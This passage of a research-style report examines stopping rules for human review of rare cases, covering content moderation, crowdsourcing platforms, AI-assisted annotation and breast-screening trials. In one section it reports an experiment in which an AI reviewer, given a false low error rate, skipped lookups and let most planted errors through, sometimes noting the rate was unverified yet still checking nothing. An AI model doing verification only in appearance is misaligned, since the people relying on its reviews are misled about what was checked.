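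These reviewers' votes are still useful evidence if the rule weights them correctly. Suppose they wrongly flag only 5% of acceptable posts. A "harmful" vote should then multiply the odds that a post is harmful by 9.8, and an "acceptable" vote should multiply them by only 0.54. With these ratios and a 95% threshold, one "acceptable" vote can't close a post, and the miss rate falls from 82% to about 30%. But the ratios have to come from reviewers who work at a similar base rate with similar feedback, because reviewers tested on a set that is half harmful would be using a different criterion.

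*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an earlier series of experiments that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one remedy led people to find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were frequent and participants received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

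### The DiagnosUs experiment

In Study 2, Epping and colleagues tried a similar remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers. Participants got immediate feedback on these, and their answers determined their place on the leaderboard. The other two thirds were images that needed labels, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition.

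The experiment varied the share of blasts among the test items, which was either 20% or 50%, and the response format. Participants either chose yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast. The researchers randomly assigned the platform's users to the four resulting conditions, and 290 people took part, with 67 to 75 in each.

Making half of the test items blasts lowered the miss rate and raised the false-alarm rate for both kinds of answer, even though the images to be labelled had not changed. It also brought the two error rates much closer together. This is the prevalence effect in reverse, and participants could not see the setting that produced it.

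The researchers also corrected the stated probabilities after the fact, a step called *recalibration*. It replaces each probability *p* with a new one, *f*, such that

log-odds of *f* = α × log-odds of *p* + β

Here α stretches or compresses the probabilities and β moves them all up or down. Epping and colleagues estimated both numbers from the test items. They first recalibrated each person's answers, then averaged nine people's answers per image and recalibrated the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the test items were blasts. An image counts as a blast if its final probability is above 50%.

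| Answers used | Misses, one person | False alarms, one person | Misses, nine people | False alarms, nine people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | under 3% |
| Probabilities as stated | 35–40% | 10–15% | well below 28% | under 3% |
| Probabilities recalibrated per person | 58% | 3% | about 55% | under 3% |
| Recalibrated per person, then as a group | – | – | about 9% | about 3% |

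Recalibrating each person separately made the misses worse. One reason is the lack of data per person. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images saw only about 67 test items, about 13 of which were blasts.

Averaging can also understate the probability of a blast. Suppose 20% of images are blasts, and nine people each give one image a well-calibrated 40%. Each has found evidence that raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 2.7. If their evidence is independent, the nine factors multiply and the image is almost certainly a blast. The average is still 40%, so the image counts as a non-blast. Real reviewers share much of their evidence, so the true probability lies between 40% and near certainty. In an example that the researchers plot, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

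Recalibrating the averages corrects for this. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for example, an average of 36% becomes 75%. The miss rate then fell steeply as more people judged each image, whereas without recalibration it stayed near 55% regardless of group size.

The experiment used fixed groups, so it doesn't show what would happen if review stopped early. An average of two answers behaves differently from an average of nine, so a sequential rule would probably need a separate correction for each number of reviews. The study also covered only one task. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the labels, and those trained on the yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts in new images. If a review system used such a classifier's score as its prior, the reviewers' earlier caution would count against blasts a second time.

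### When reviewers see the AI's answer

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes because they have all seen the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text attributed to an AI, or as highlighted options. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

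| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Annotators with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, and they did not finish faster.

The suggestions changed which themes looked rare. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. An AI that tends to overlook a rare class would presumably lead annotators to find it less often, although the study did not test that.

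The influence also makes the AI look better than it is. GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a combined measure of false and missing labels) of 0.47 against the unaided annotators' majority labels, but the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. An organisation that set its priors from such labels would trust the AI too much. The themes are open to interpretation, so the study can't show which labels were more accurate. Experts might also defer less than these crowdworkers.

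Double counting the AI's opinion, as described earlier, can make a stopping rule overconfident. Suppose the AI labels every post in the invented case "acceptable" and its score sets the prior at 10% "harmful". Each reviewer sees the label, goes along with it half the time, and otherwise makes an independent judgment that is right 80% of the time. Reviewers then vote "acceptable" on 60% of harmful posts and 90% of acceptable ones. An "acceptable" vote should therefore multiply the odds that a post is harmful by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, but a rule that assumes independent judgments multiplies them by 0.25. After one such vote, the rule closes the post with 97.3% confidence that it is acceptable, when the correct figure is 93.1%.

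If the rule continues in this way, it closes 92% of the harmful posts as acceptable. The overall error rate falls only from 10% to 9.2%, with an average of 1.4 reviews per post. A manager would see little disagreement in the records and could easily take that as a sign that the reviewers are reliable. A "harmful" vote still keeps its full weight of 4, because reviewers in this example vote against the AI only after making their own judgment.

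*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) found that real reviewers don't follow an AI at a fixed rate. In the experiment, 46 people decided from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, which they knew was very rare in Europe. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each person used two AI tools in turn, for 60 patients each. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so that it suggested dengue too often. Each tool was right for exactly half of the patients shown.

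When participants' own answer was wrong and the unbalanced tool's was right, they switched to the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. But they were better at ignoring the unbalanced tool's mistakes, and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced tool. They may have noticed that the unbalanced tool kept suggesting dengue and started ignoring its advice, even when it was right.

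The unbalanced tool's advice doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. Over the session, participants also chose dengue gradually more often with the unbalanced tool before they saw the advice on each new patient, and less often with the balanced one.

If the drift is real, having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's won't make their votes fully independent, because the AI answers they saw on earlier items will still influence them. The evidence for the drift is tentative, because the researchers added that analysis after preregistering the study, the patients were synthetic, and the tool was wrong half the time, which is much worse than most organisations would use. The bias also favoured a disease that is rare in reality. A moderation model trained mostly on acceptable posts would err towards the common answer,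 and reviewers might respond differently.

### Reviewers who are told the wrong error rate

Besides the AI's answer to an item, reviewers often have some idea of how reliable the AI is in general. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how this belief affects checking. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it then takes *R* minutes, while an error that escapes costs *c* minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above

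*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

and the best checking time is κ × log(*q*/*q*†). As in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, every checked draft has the same remaining risk, here *q*†. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that escape until it is so accurate that nobody needs to check it.

This holds only if the reviewer knows *q*. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, *q*† is 0.85%. If 20% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for 15.8 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. A reviewer who believes that only 2% contain an error will check each draft for 4.3 minutes, and 8.5% will go out with an error. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the additional missed errors turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. If the true rate were 2% and the reviewer believed it was 20%, the net loss would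 be only 7 minutes per draft.

Lijo tested these predictions on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5, each with nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 10 hours of lost time, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

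When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked more as that rate rose, but the increase was not gradual, as the theory predicts it should be. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either every line or none. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. None of the drafts in the 2% condition contained an error, so this part of the test could not reveal anything like the prevalence effect.

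The other part used 40 drafts, of which 12 contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the model caught all 12. When they gave a false rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed 9 of the 12. It corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up. A third version of the instructions gave the 3% rate but added that claims about the drafter's record were unverified, and the model still missed 7 of the 12. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it wrote that the 3% rate was unverified and then looked nothing up.

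## Running services in labelling, content moderation and breast screening

Labelling platforms, social networks and breast-screening programmes already use a score, or the agreement among reviewers so far, to decide how many people look at an item. Their published evidence on rare cases ranges from none to a randomised trial with two years of follow-up.

### Toloka's dynamic overlap

Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, offers a rule much like the one in the invented case. It calls the number of people who complete the same task the "overlap". For *dynamic overlap*, the customer sets a minimum and maximum number of reviewers, and the confidence that their combined answer must reach. Each task first goes to the minimum number of people. If Toloka calculates that the confidence in their combined answer is too low, it sends the task to more people until the answer reaches the required confidence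 or the task reaches the maximum number of reviewers. The customer's budget estimate assumes the minimum, so disputed tasks push the cost above it.

Toloka advises customers to require a confidence between 70% and 95%, and recommends 80% as the best balance of price and quality. According to its guide, requiring more than 90% raises costs but not average accuracy. This suggests that extra reviewers often repeat the mistakes of the first ones, as Groz and colleagues found for difficult questions. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of accuracy on a rare class.

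The guide describes one confidence level for all answers. Toloka's *DynamicOverlapConfig*, a reference page for developers, also lists a single minimum confidence. With these settings, a customer can't require 99% confidence to close a post as acceptable but only 80% to close it as harmful.

Neither document mentions a base rate, so suppose both answers start out equally likely. In the invented case, which requires at least two reviewers and 80% confidence, two matching votes close a post. If the first two reviewers disagree, the third decides. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 posts.

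| Votes | Harmful posts | Acceptable posts | Calculated confidence | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two "harmful" | 64 | 36 | 94% | 64% |
| Two "harmful", one "acceptable" | 26 | 58 | 80% | 31% |
| Two "acceptable" | 4 | 576 | 94% | 99% |
| Two "acceptable", one "harmful" | 6 | 230 | 80% | 97% |

Starting each post at even odds protects the rare harmful posts, since only about 10% of them are closed as acceptable. But half of the posts labelled harmful are actually acceptable, even though the calculated confidence is never below 80%. According to the developer page, confidence must exceed the required level, not just reach it. If so, a two-to-one vote, which gives exactly 80%, would keep the post open. The share of harmful posts closed as acceptable would then fall to about 6%, provided the maximum number of votes were high enough.

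Toloka weights each vote by the reviewer's "skill", and recommends measuring skill as the percentage of control tasks (tasks with known answers) that the reviewer got right. A reviewer can score well on this measure while missing every rare case. If 10% of the control tasks are harmful posts, someone who always answers "acceptable" scores 90%. Starting from even odds, two such reviewers would close any post as acceptable with a calculated confidence of almost 99%, although their votes provide no evidence about it. SWAP avoids this by measuring each volunteer's accuracy on the two classes separately.

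Toloka last updated the guide in February 2023 and the developer page in August 2023, so the feature may have changed since. Neither page gives results for rare answers.

### Meta's Dynamic Multi-Review

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, last updated in November 2024, briefly describes a system called Dynamic Multi-Review. After someone has reviewed a post on Facebook or Instagram, the system can send it to more reviewers, and the case closes when a majority agree. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how fast the post is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could contribute to, for example if it may violate Meta's rules on sexual exploitation or dangerous organisations.

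These factors reflect how much harm a mistake could do more than how uncertain the answer is. That is sensible, but it means a rare kind of post gets extra reviews only if it is popular or someone has recognised it as potentially serious. A coded threat in a small group might meet neither condition.

Meta's description does not specify the number of reviews for each level of risk, any maximum, or what happens in a tie. It also does not specify whether later reviewers can see earlier decisions or whether more accurate reviewers' votes count for more. There are no figures on how often another review changes the result or how many harmful posts the majority allows.

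Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports "further investment" in the system during the first half of 2025. In March 2025, Meta had asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, how to extend extra review to more users. The aim was to reduce over-enforcement, or action against posts that break no rules. Turner does not give the size of the investment or its effect on errors.

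Extra review meant to reduce over-enforcement can increase misses. In the invented case, a single reviewer flags 80 of the 100 harmful posts and 180 of the 900 acceptable ones. Suppose only these flagged posts go to two more reviewers.

| Condition for removing a flagged post | Harmful posts left up | Acceptable posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| No further review | 20 | 180 |
| At least two of the three reviewers vote "harmful" | 23 | 65 |
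| All three reviewers vote "harmful" | 49 | 7 |

Meta has not said publicly whether Dynamic Multi-Review works like the second row, or whether it also sends back posts that the first reviewer passed. The third row resembles part of cross-check, a separate programme that adds reviews before Meta removes certain posts. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022), flagged posts by users on special lists stayed up until at least two further teams had found a violation, and review ended as soon as any reviewer found none. The later teams had more expertise than ordinary reviewers, so the miss rate was probably lower than in the table. Still, Meta told the Board that it preferred under-enforcement to over-enforcement for these posts.

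Cross-check also shows how much the default rule matters when reviewers run out of time. An algorithm selected other flagged posts for a second review, regardless of who wrote them. In early 2022, reviewers reversed the first decision on 70% to 80% of the posts they reached. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta applied the first decision. The Board concluded that Meta was very likely enforcing many mistaken decisions as a result.

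A high reversal rate doesn't prove that the second decision was right. According to the Board, Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The rate also covers only posts that had already been flagged, so it leaves out harmful posts that passed the first check.

Meta declined to publish the detailed criteria for its cross-check lists because people could use them to manipulate the system. This concern is reasonable and similar to Bartolucci and Vivo's warning about people who tailor their cases to a known threshold. It is a much weaker reason for withholding overall miss rates, because knowing those rates would hardly help anyone avoid review.

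### When a language model should escalate a decision

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, study an earlier step, where a language model's moderation decision is either accepted or sent to a person. The model outputs one of four codes: yes, no, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. A second, simpler model then estimates the probability that this answer is right, using the probabilities the language model gave to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether its answer was one of the two inconclusive codes. A person reviews the decision if the estimate is below a threshold.

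The inconclusive codes could help with unusual items. A post with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one that the policy doesn't cover can go to the people who write the policy. The language models assigned these codes to less than 5% of the data.

One test used English texts in categories such as hate and violence. The test set contained 900 decisions by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and 150 of them were wrong. The table compares the combined estimate with a simple measure, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable answers. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

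| Basis for escalation | Decisions sent to people | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 |
| Combined estimate | 148 | 105 |

The combined estimate needed fewer than half as many reviews, but caught 12 fewer errors.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what an error costs. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an undetected error. They report a total cost of $38 for the combined estimate, $132 for the simple measure and $127 for trusting every answer. However, their formula subtracts the cost of each caught error from a total that already excludes it. Counting each missed error and each review once gives about $118, $207 and $127 respectively. The combined estimate is still much cheaper than the simple measure, but it saves only about 7% compared with having no reviewers.

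If an error cost more than about 15 reviews, the simple measure would be the better choice at these settings because it catches more errors. With a new threshold, the combined estimate could become the better choice again. Bachar and colleagues' method assumes a fixed cost, though they acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the content.

On a harder set of short videos in 12 languages, the combined estimate reduced the number of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decisions that people had to review from 90 to 20. But it caught only 8 of the 45 errors, and it was worse than the simple measure at ranking wrong answers below right ones. A low escalation rate can therefore mean that the system is missing errors. The study also counts harmful posts that the model passed and acceptable posts that it flagged as the same kind of error, so it doesn't show how well the method worked for harmful posts.

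### The MASAI trial

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although they find cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 of the women screened. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether programmes could use an AI risk score to decide which mammograms need a second reader.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned women at four screening sites to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The same 16 radiologists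 worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

Besides choosing the number of readers, the AI let radiologists see its score and could mark suspicious areas when the score was 8 to 10. Radiologists were to look at the marks only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall any woman whose examination was in the highest 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

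*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the results of two years of follow-up. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Sensitivity* is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and the miss rate is the share it didn't find.

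| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The miss rate fell from 26.2% to 19.5%.

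The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but did not establish a decrease. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them increased the measured sensitivity without helping the patients.

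The types of cancer suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). At screening, radiologists didn't find more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the ones most likely to be harmless, in the AI group than in the comparison group.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method.

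### Why fewer readings did not mean more missed cancers

The most obvious reason is that every image still had at least one reader. Lång and colleagues report how many cancers were found at each risk level among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
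| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At a score of 8 or 9, the chance that readers would find a cancer was about 0.5%. A rule with a 95% threshold would therefore have closed all examinations with scores of 1 to 9 as normal before anyone saw them, and missed 36 of the 244 cancers (15%). The trial kept the first reader for every examination and used the score to decide whether to add a second.

The researchers also considered cancers when they chose the cut-off. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in examinations with a score of 10. The second readings therefore covered the examinations that contained most of the detectable cancers, even though about 93% of the women with that score had no cancer found. An organisation that looked only at overall confidence would have seen little reason to read those images twice.

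A single reader's suspicion could also keep a case open. Radiologists could recall a woman or refer a difficult image to a consensus meeting, where two of them assessed it together. They referred 3.8% of examinations in the AI group and 3.7% in the standard group to these meetings. Under a majority vote, by contrast, a reader who noticed an unusual cancer could be outvoted by two colleagues who missed it.

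But fewer readings alone would not be expected to find more cancers. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group of this size. The help from the AI's scores and marks must have more than made up for any loss. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another Swedish trial, instead used AI to replace one of the two readers. It found only 4% more cancers than standard reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review. The MASAI result therefore supports combining fewer readings with AI scores and marks, but is poor evidence for a stopping rule that reduces reviews without helping reviewers.

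The trial also deliberately used the prevalence effect. Hernström and colleagues expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high score and to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low one. The drawback is that only one radiologist reads the images of a cancer with a low score, having just learned that cancer is unlikely. The AI did not score the standard group's images during the trial, so that group's results can't show how many low-score cancers a second reader would have caught.

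Screening with AI may have been worse at detecting invasive lobular cancer, an unusual type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers in the AI group and 40 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues consider whether these cancers tend to get low AI scores, but note that an earlier study does not support this. A Spanish study also found fewer of them with AI, again with small numbers.

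The results may also apply less well elsewhere, because all the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read images alone. A cut-off that works in one place may also need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's AI system at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from earlier data to require a new cut-off.

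### Germany's "normal" tag and safety net

The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every image and used AI to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used one.

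The AI used two thresholds. It tagged examinations with very low scores, 57% of the total, as "normal". Those with very high scores, about 1.5%, activated a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist then called one of these high-scoring examinations normal, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The AI made no suggestion for the remaining examinations.

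The safety-net warning appeared only when a radiologist was about to close a case that the AI had rated highly suspicious, so it acted directly on the decision to stop. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, with a similar recall rate. The adjustment matters because the study wasn't randomised. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to get through the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As in MASAI, some of the additional cancers may have been harmless. The rate of cancers confined to the milk ducts was 1.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the other.

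The "normal" tag probably reduced the attention that images received, even though the number of readers stayed the same. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination with the tag and 30 seconds when the AI made no suggestion. Easy images take less time anyway, but radiologists in the AI group also found cancer in a smaller proportion of the examinations that the AI classified as normal, which suggests less attention. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, compared with 25 in 107,164 in the other group.

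If the rate had been the same in both groups, radiologists would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group, 16 more than they did. The difference is only just larger than chance would readily explain, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could account for it. If the tag did cause them to miss some cancers, the 204 found through the safety net far outnumber those missed. However, the safety net does not help women whose cancers the AI classifies as normal.

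Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 57%, and the AI group would still have had a detection rate almost 17% higher than the other group. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the tagged images. This is a small share of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, but the calculation includes only cancers that someone found. Leaving these images unread would also remove the readers who could notice that the AI had begun to overlook a new or unusual type of cancer.

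### Closed items that nobody checks again

Screening programmes eventually learn about many of their misses because the patients develop symptoms. MASAI could use Sweden's cancer registry to count interval cancers, regardless of what the radiologists had decided. Not all of these were mistakes, since some cancers are not yet visible at screening. In the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have shown such signs. The count omits slow-growing cancers that cause no symptoms within two years.

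PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to confirm diagnoses that began with a recall but too short to measure how many cancers the readers had missed. Radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net warnings. Some of these rejections may have correctly avoided a needless recall, and others may have missed a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to study the rejected warnings after two to three years of follow-up.

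If reviewers miss a harmful post, nothing reliably brings it back to the platform's attention in the way that symptoms can reveal a missed cancer. Users may report it, but a coded threat may reach only people who don't understand it or who approve of it. Control tasks with known answers don't solve the problem, because they test reviewers only on the kinds of harm that the task writers already knew about.

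Suppose 50 of the 900 posts counted as acceptable in the invented case are coded threats, and reviewers flag 20% of them, the same rate as for acceptable posts. The votes, the number of reviews per post and the level of disagreement would look the same as if all 900 posts were acceptable. Under the original 95% rule, 40 of the 50 threats would close after one vote. Only a check that doesn't depend on those votes, such as a random audit by people who know the code, could reveal them.

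## Changing the rule so that rare items get enough review

With a base rate of 10%, the odds that a post is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and the 95% rule closes it as acceptable once they reach 19 to 1. Votes need to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1, and a single "acceptable" vote raises them by a factor of 4. To close the post as harmful, votes have to shift the odds by a factor of 171 in the other direction. An organisation that wants fewer misses must therefore require more evidence before it closes a post as acceptable, which it can do in several ways.

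### Limits on the evidence alone

Wald's original test does not use the base rate. It tracks the likelihood ratio of the votes, which starts at 1 for every post, and stops when the ratio reaches an upper limit *A* or a lower limit *B*. The organisation chooses the miss rate β and the false-alarm rate α it will allow, and these determine the limits.

Suppose that every post stops exactly at a limit. At the upper limit, the votes are *A* times as probable for a harmful post as for an acceptable one, so a harmful post is *A* times as likely to end there. A share 1 − β of harmful posts and a share α of acceptable ones end there, which means that 1 − β = *A*α. The same argument at the lower limit gives β = *B*(1 − α). The limits are therefore

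*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α)

Neither limit depends on the base rate. If both error rates may be up to 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, and with 80%-accurate reviewers, review of a post ends once either side leads by three votes. This is the same as the even start described earlier, and it misses 1.5% of harmful posts whether one post in ten is harmful or one in a thousand. It would also treat the two languages in the earlier example alike.

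The reliability of a "harmful" label still depends on the base rate. The share of "harmful" labels that are wrong rises from the 12% calculated earlier to 61% if the base rate is 1%, and to 94% if it is 0.1%. The organisation can reduce that share by allowing fewer false alarms. With α at 0.5% and β at 5%, a post needs a lead of four votes to be closed as harmful and still needs a lead of three to be closed as acceptable.

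*Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013) gives the method for converting a probability threshold into a likelihood-ratio limit, which is to divide the odds at the threshold by the odds at the start. At a 10% base rate, the two 95% thresholds correspond to likelihood ratios of 171 and 0.47. At a 1% base rate, the lower limit rises to 5.2. The likelihood ratio starts at 1, already below that limit, so every post closes before anyone reviews it.

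The formulas for *A* and *B* ignore overshoot, the jump past a limit that occurs because each vote counts as a whole step. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that these limits guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most α + β. With both targets at 5%, one of the rates could be as high as 5.3%. Limits of 1/α and β keep each rate within its target but usually require more observations. Overshoot also wastes reviews, because the three-vote lead produces a likelihood ratio of 64 when 19 would be enough. Fischer and Ramdas reduce this waste by increasing the weight of each observation as far as the permitted error allows. In their simulations, the method kept both error rates within their targets and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate limits.

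An organisation that leaves out the base rate can still use the AI's score by counting it as a first vote. That vote's weight is the odds implied by the score divided by the odds implied by the base rate. A score of 30% has a weight of 3.9, almost the same as one "harmful" vote. A score of 4% has a weight of 0.375, so the post needs a lead of two votes instead of three to close as acceptable. Only posts scored below about 0.6% would close with no review, compared with 5% under the original rule. All of this assumes the scores are right.

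### A lower limit for the common answer

If the organisation prefers to keep working with the posterior, it can set a separate limit for each answer. The share of rare items found, *s*, was derived earlier as *U*(*p* − *L*)/[*p*(*U* − *L*)]. Solving for the lower limit gives

*L* = *Up*(1 − *s*)/(*U* − *sp*)

To find 95% of harmful posts with *U* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.10, *L* must be 0.00475/0.855, or about 0.6%. The rule then closes a post as harmful at 95% confidence but as acceptable only at 99.4%. Reaching 99.4% again takes a lead of three "acceptable" votes, since a lead of two leaves a 0.7% probability that the post is harmful.

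The limit is close to the base rate times the permitted miss rate, so it has to change with the base rate. If harmful posts fell to 1% of the stream and the organisation left *L* at 0.6%, the miss rate with exact limits would rise from 5% to 55%. The correct limit would be 0.05%. How well such a low limit works depends on how accurately the reviewers' accuracies are estimated. Space Warps retired images at a probability of 1 in 10 million and still lost a third of the known lenses.

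### A minimum number of agreeing reviews

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of "acceptable" votes, whatever the calculated confidence. If the 95% rule also requires at least two "acceptable" votes to close a post as acceptable, the miss rate falls from 24.9% to 12.9%, and the average rises from 1.9 reviews per post to 3.0. Requiring at least two more "acceptable" votes than "harmful" votes is stricter, because a post with two "acceptable" votes and one "harmful" vote stays open. This reduces the miss rate to 6.2% and raises the average to 3.6 reviews per post. Both changes require about 87 extra reviews for each additional harmful post found.

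Requiring a minimum number of reviews also reduces how many harmful posts are missed because of the AI's score. Under the 95% rule, a post scored at 4% closes with no review. If every post must have at least one review, the rule finds 60% of the harmful posts with that score instead of none. This takes an average of 1.5 reviews per post, or about 61 for each harmful post found.

The minimum can also grow with the number of votes. Abraham and colleagues propose a rule for cases where nothing is known about individual reviewers. It uses no prior and gives every vote the same weight. With *t* votes so far, it stops when the lead of one answer is at least

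*C*√*t* − ε*t*

where the organisation chooses *C* and ε. The square root is there because, if reviewers were only guessing, the typical lead would grow with √*t*. With *C* = 1.5 and ε = 0, three unanimous votes close an item, but after one dissent it takes five votes to one. A positive ε eventually lowers the required lead, so that review of an evenly divided item can end.

Because the rule does not assume that reviewers are 80% accurate, it requires many more votes on difficult items rather than closing them with the false confidence described earlier. With ε = 0, the expected number of votes grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two answers' vote shares, so an item that splits reviewers 55 to 45 takes roughly 36 times as many votes as one that splits them 80 to 20.

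Caution of this kind can require many extra labels. *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (2022) compares stopping rules in simulations based on workers' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The target was 95% accuracy. A rule based on confidence bounds reached almost 99% but collected far more labels than it needed. A rule based on a likelihood ratio used fewer labels.

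### Limits set by the cost of each error

None of these rules contains the harm that an error does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, build it in. They minimise the expected cost per item, which in its general form is

π₀*w*₀ × false-alarm rate + π₁*w*₁ × miss rate + *c* × expected number of reviews

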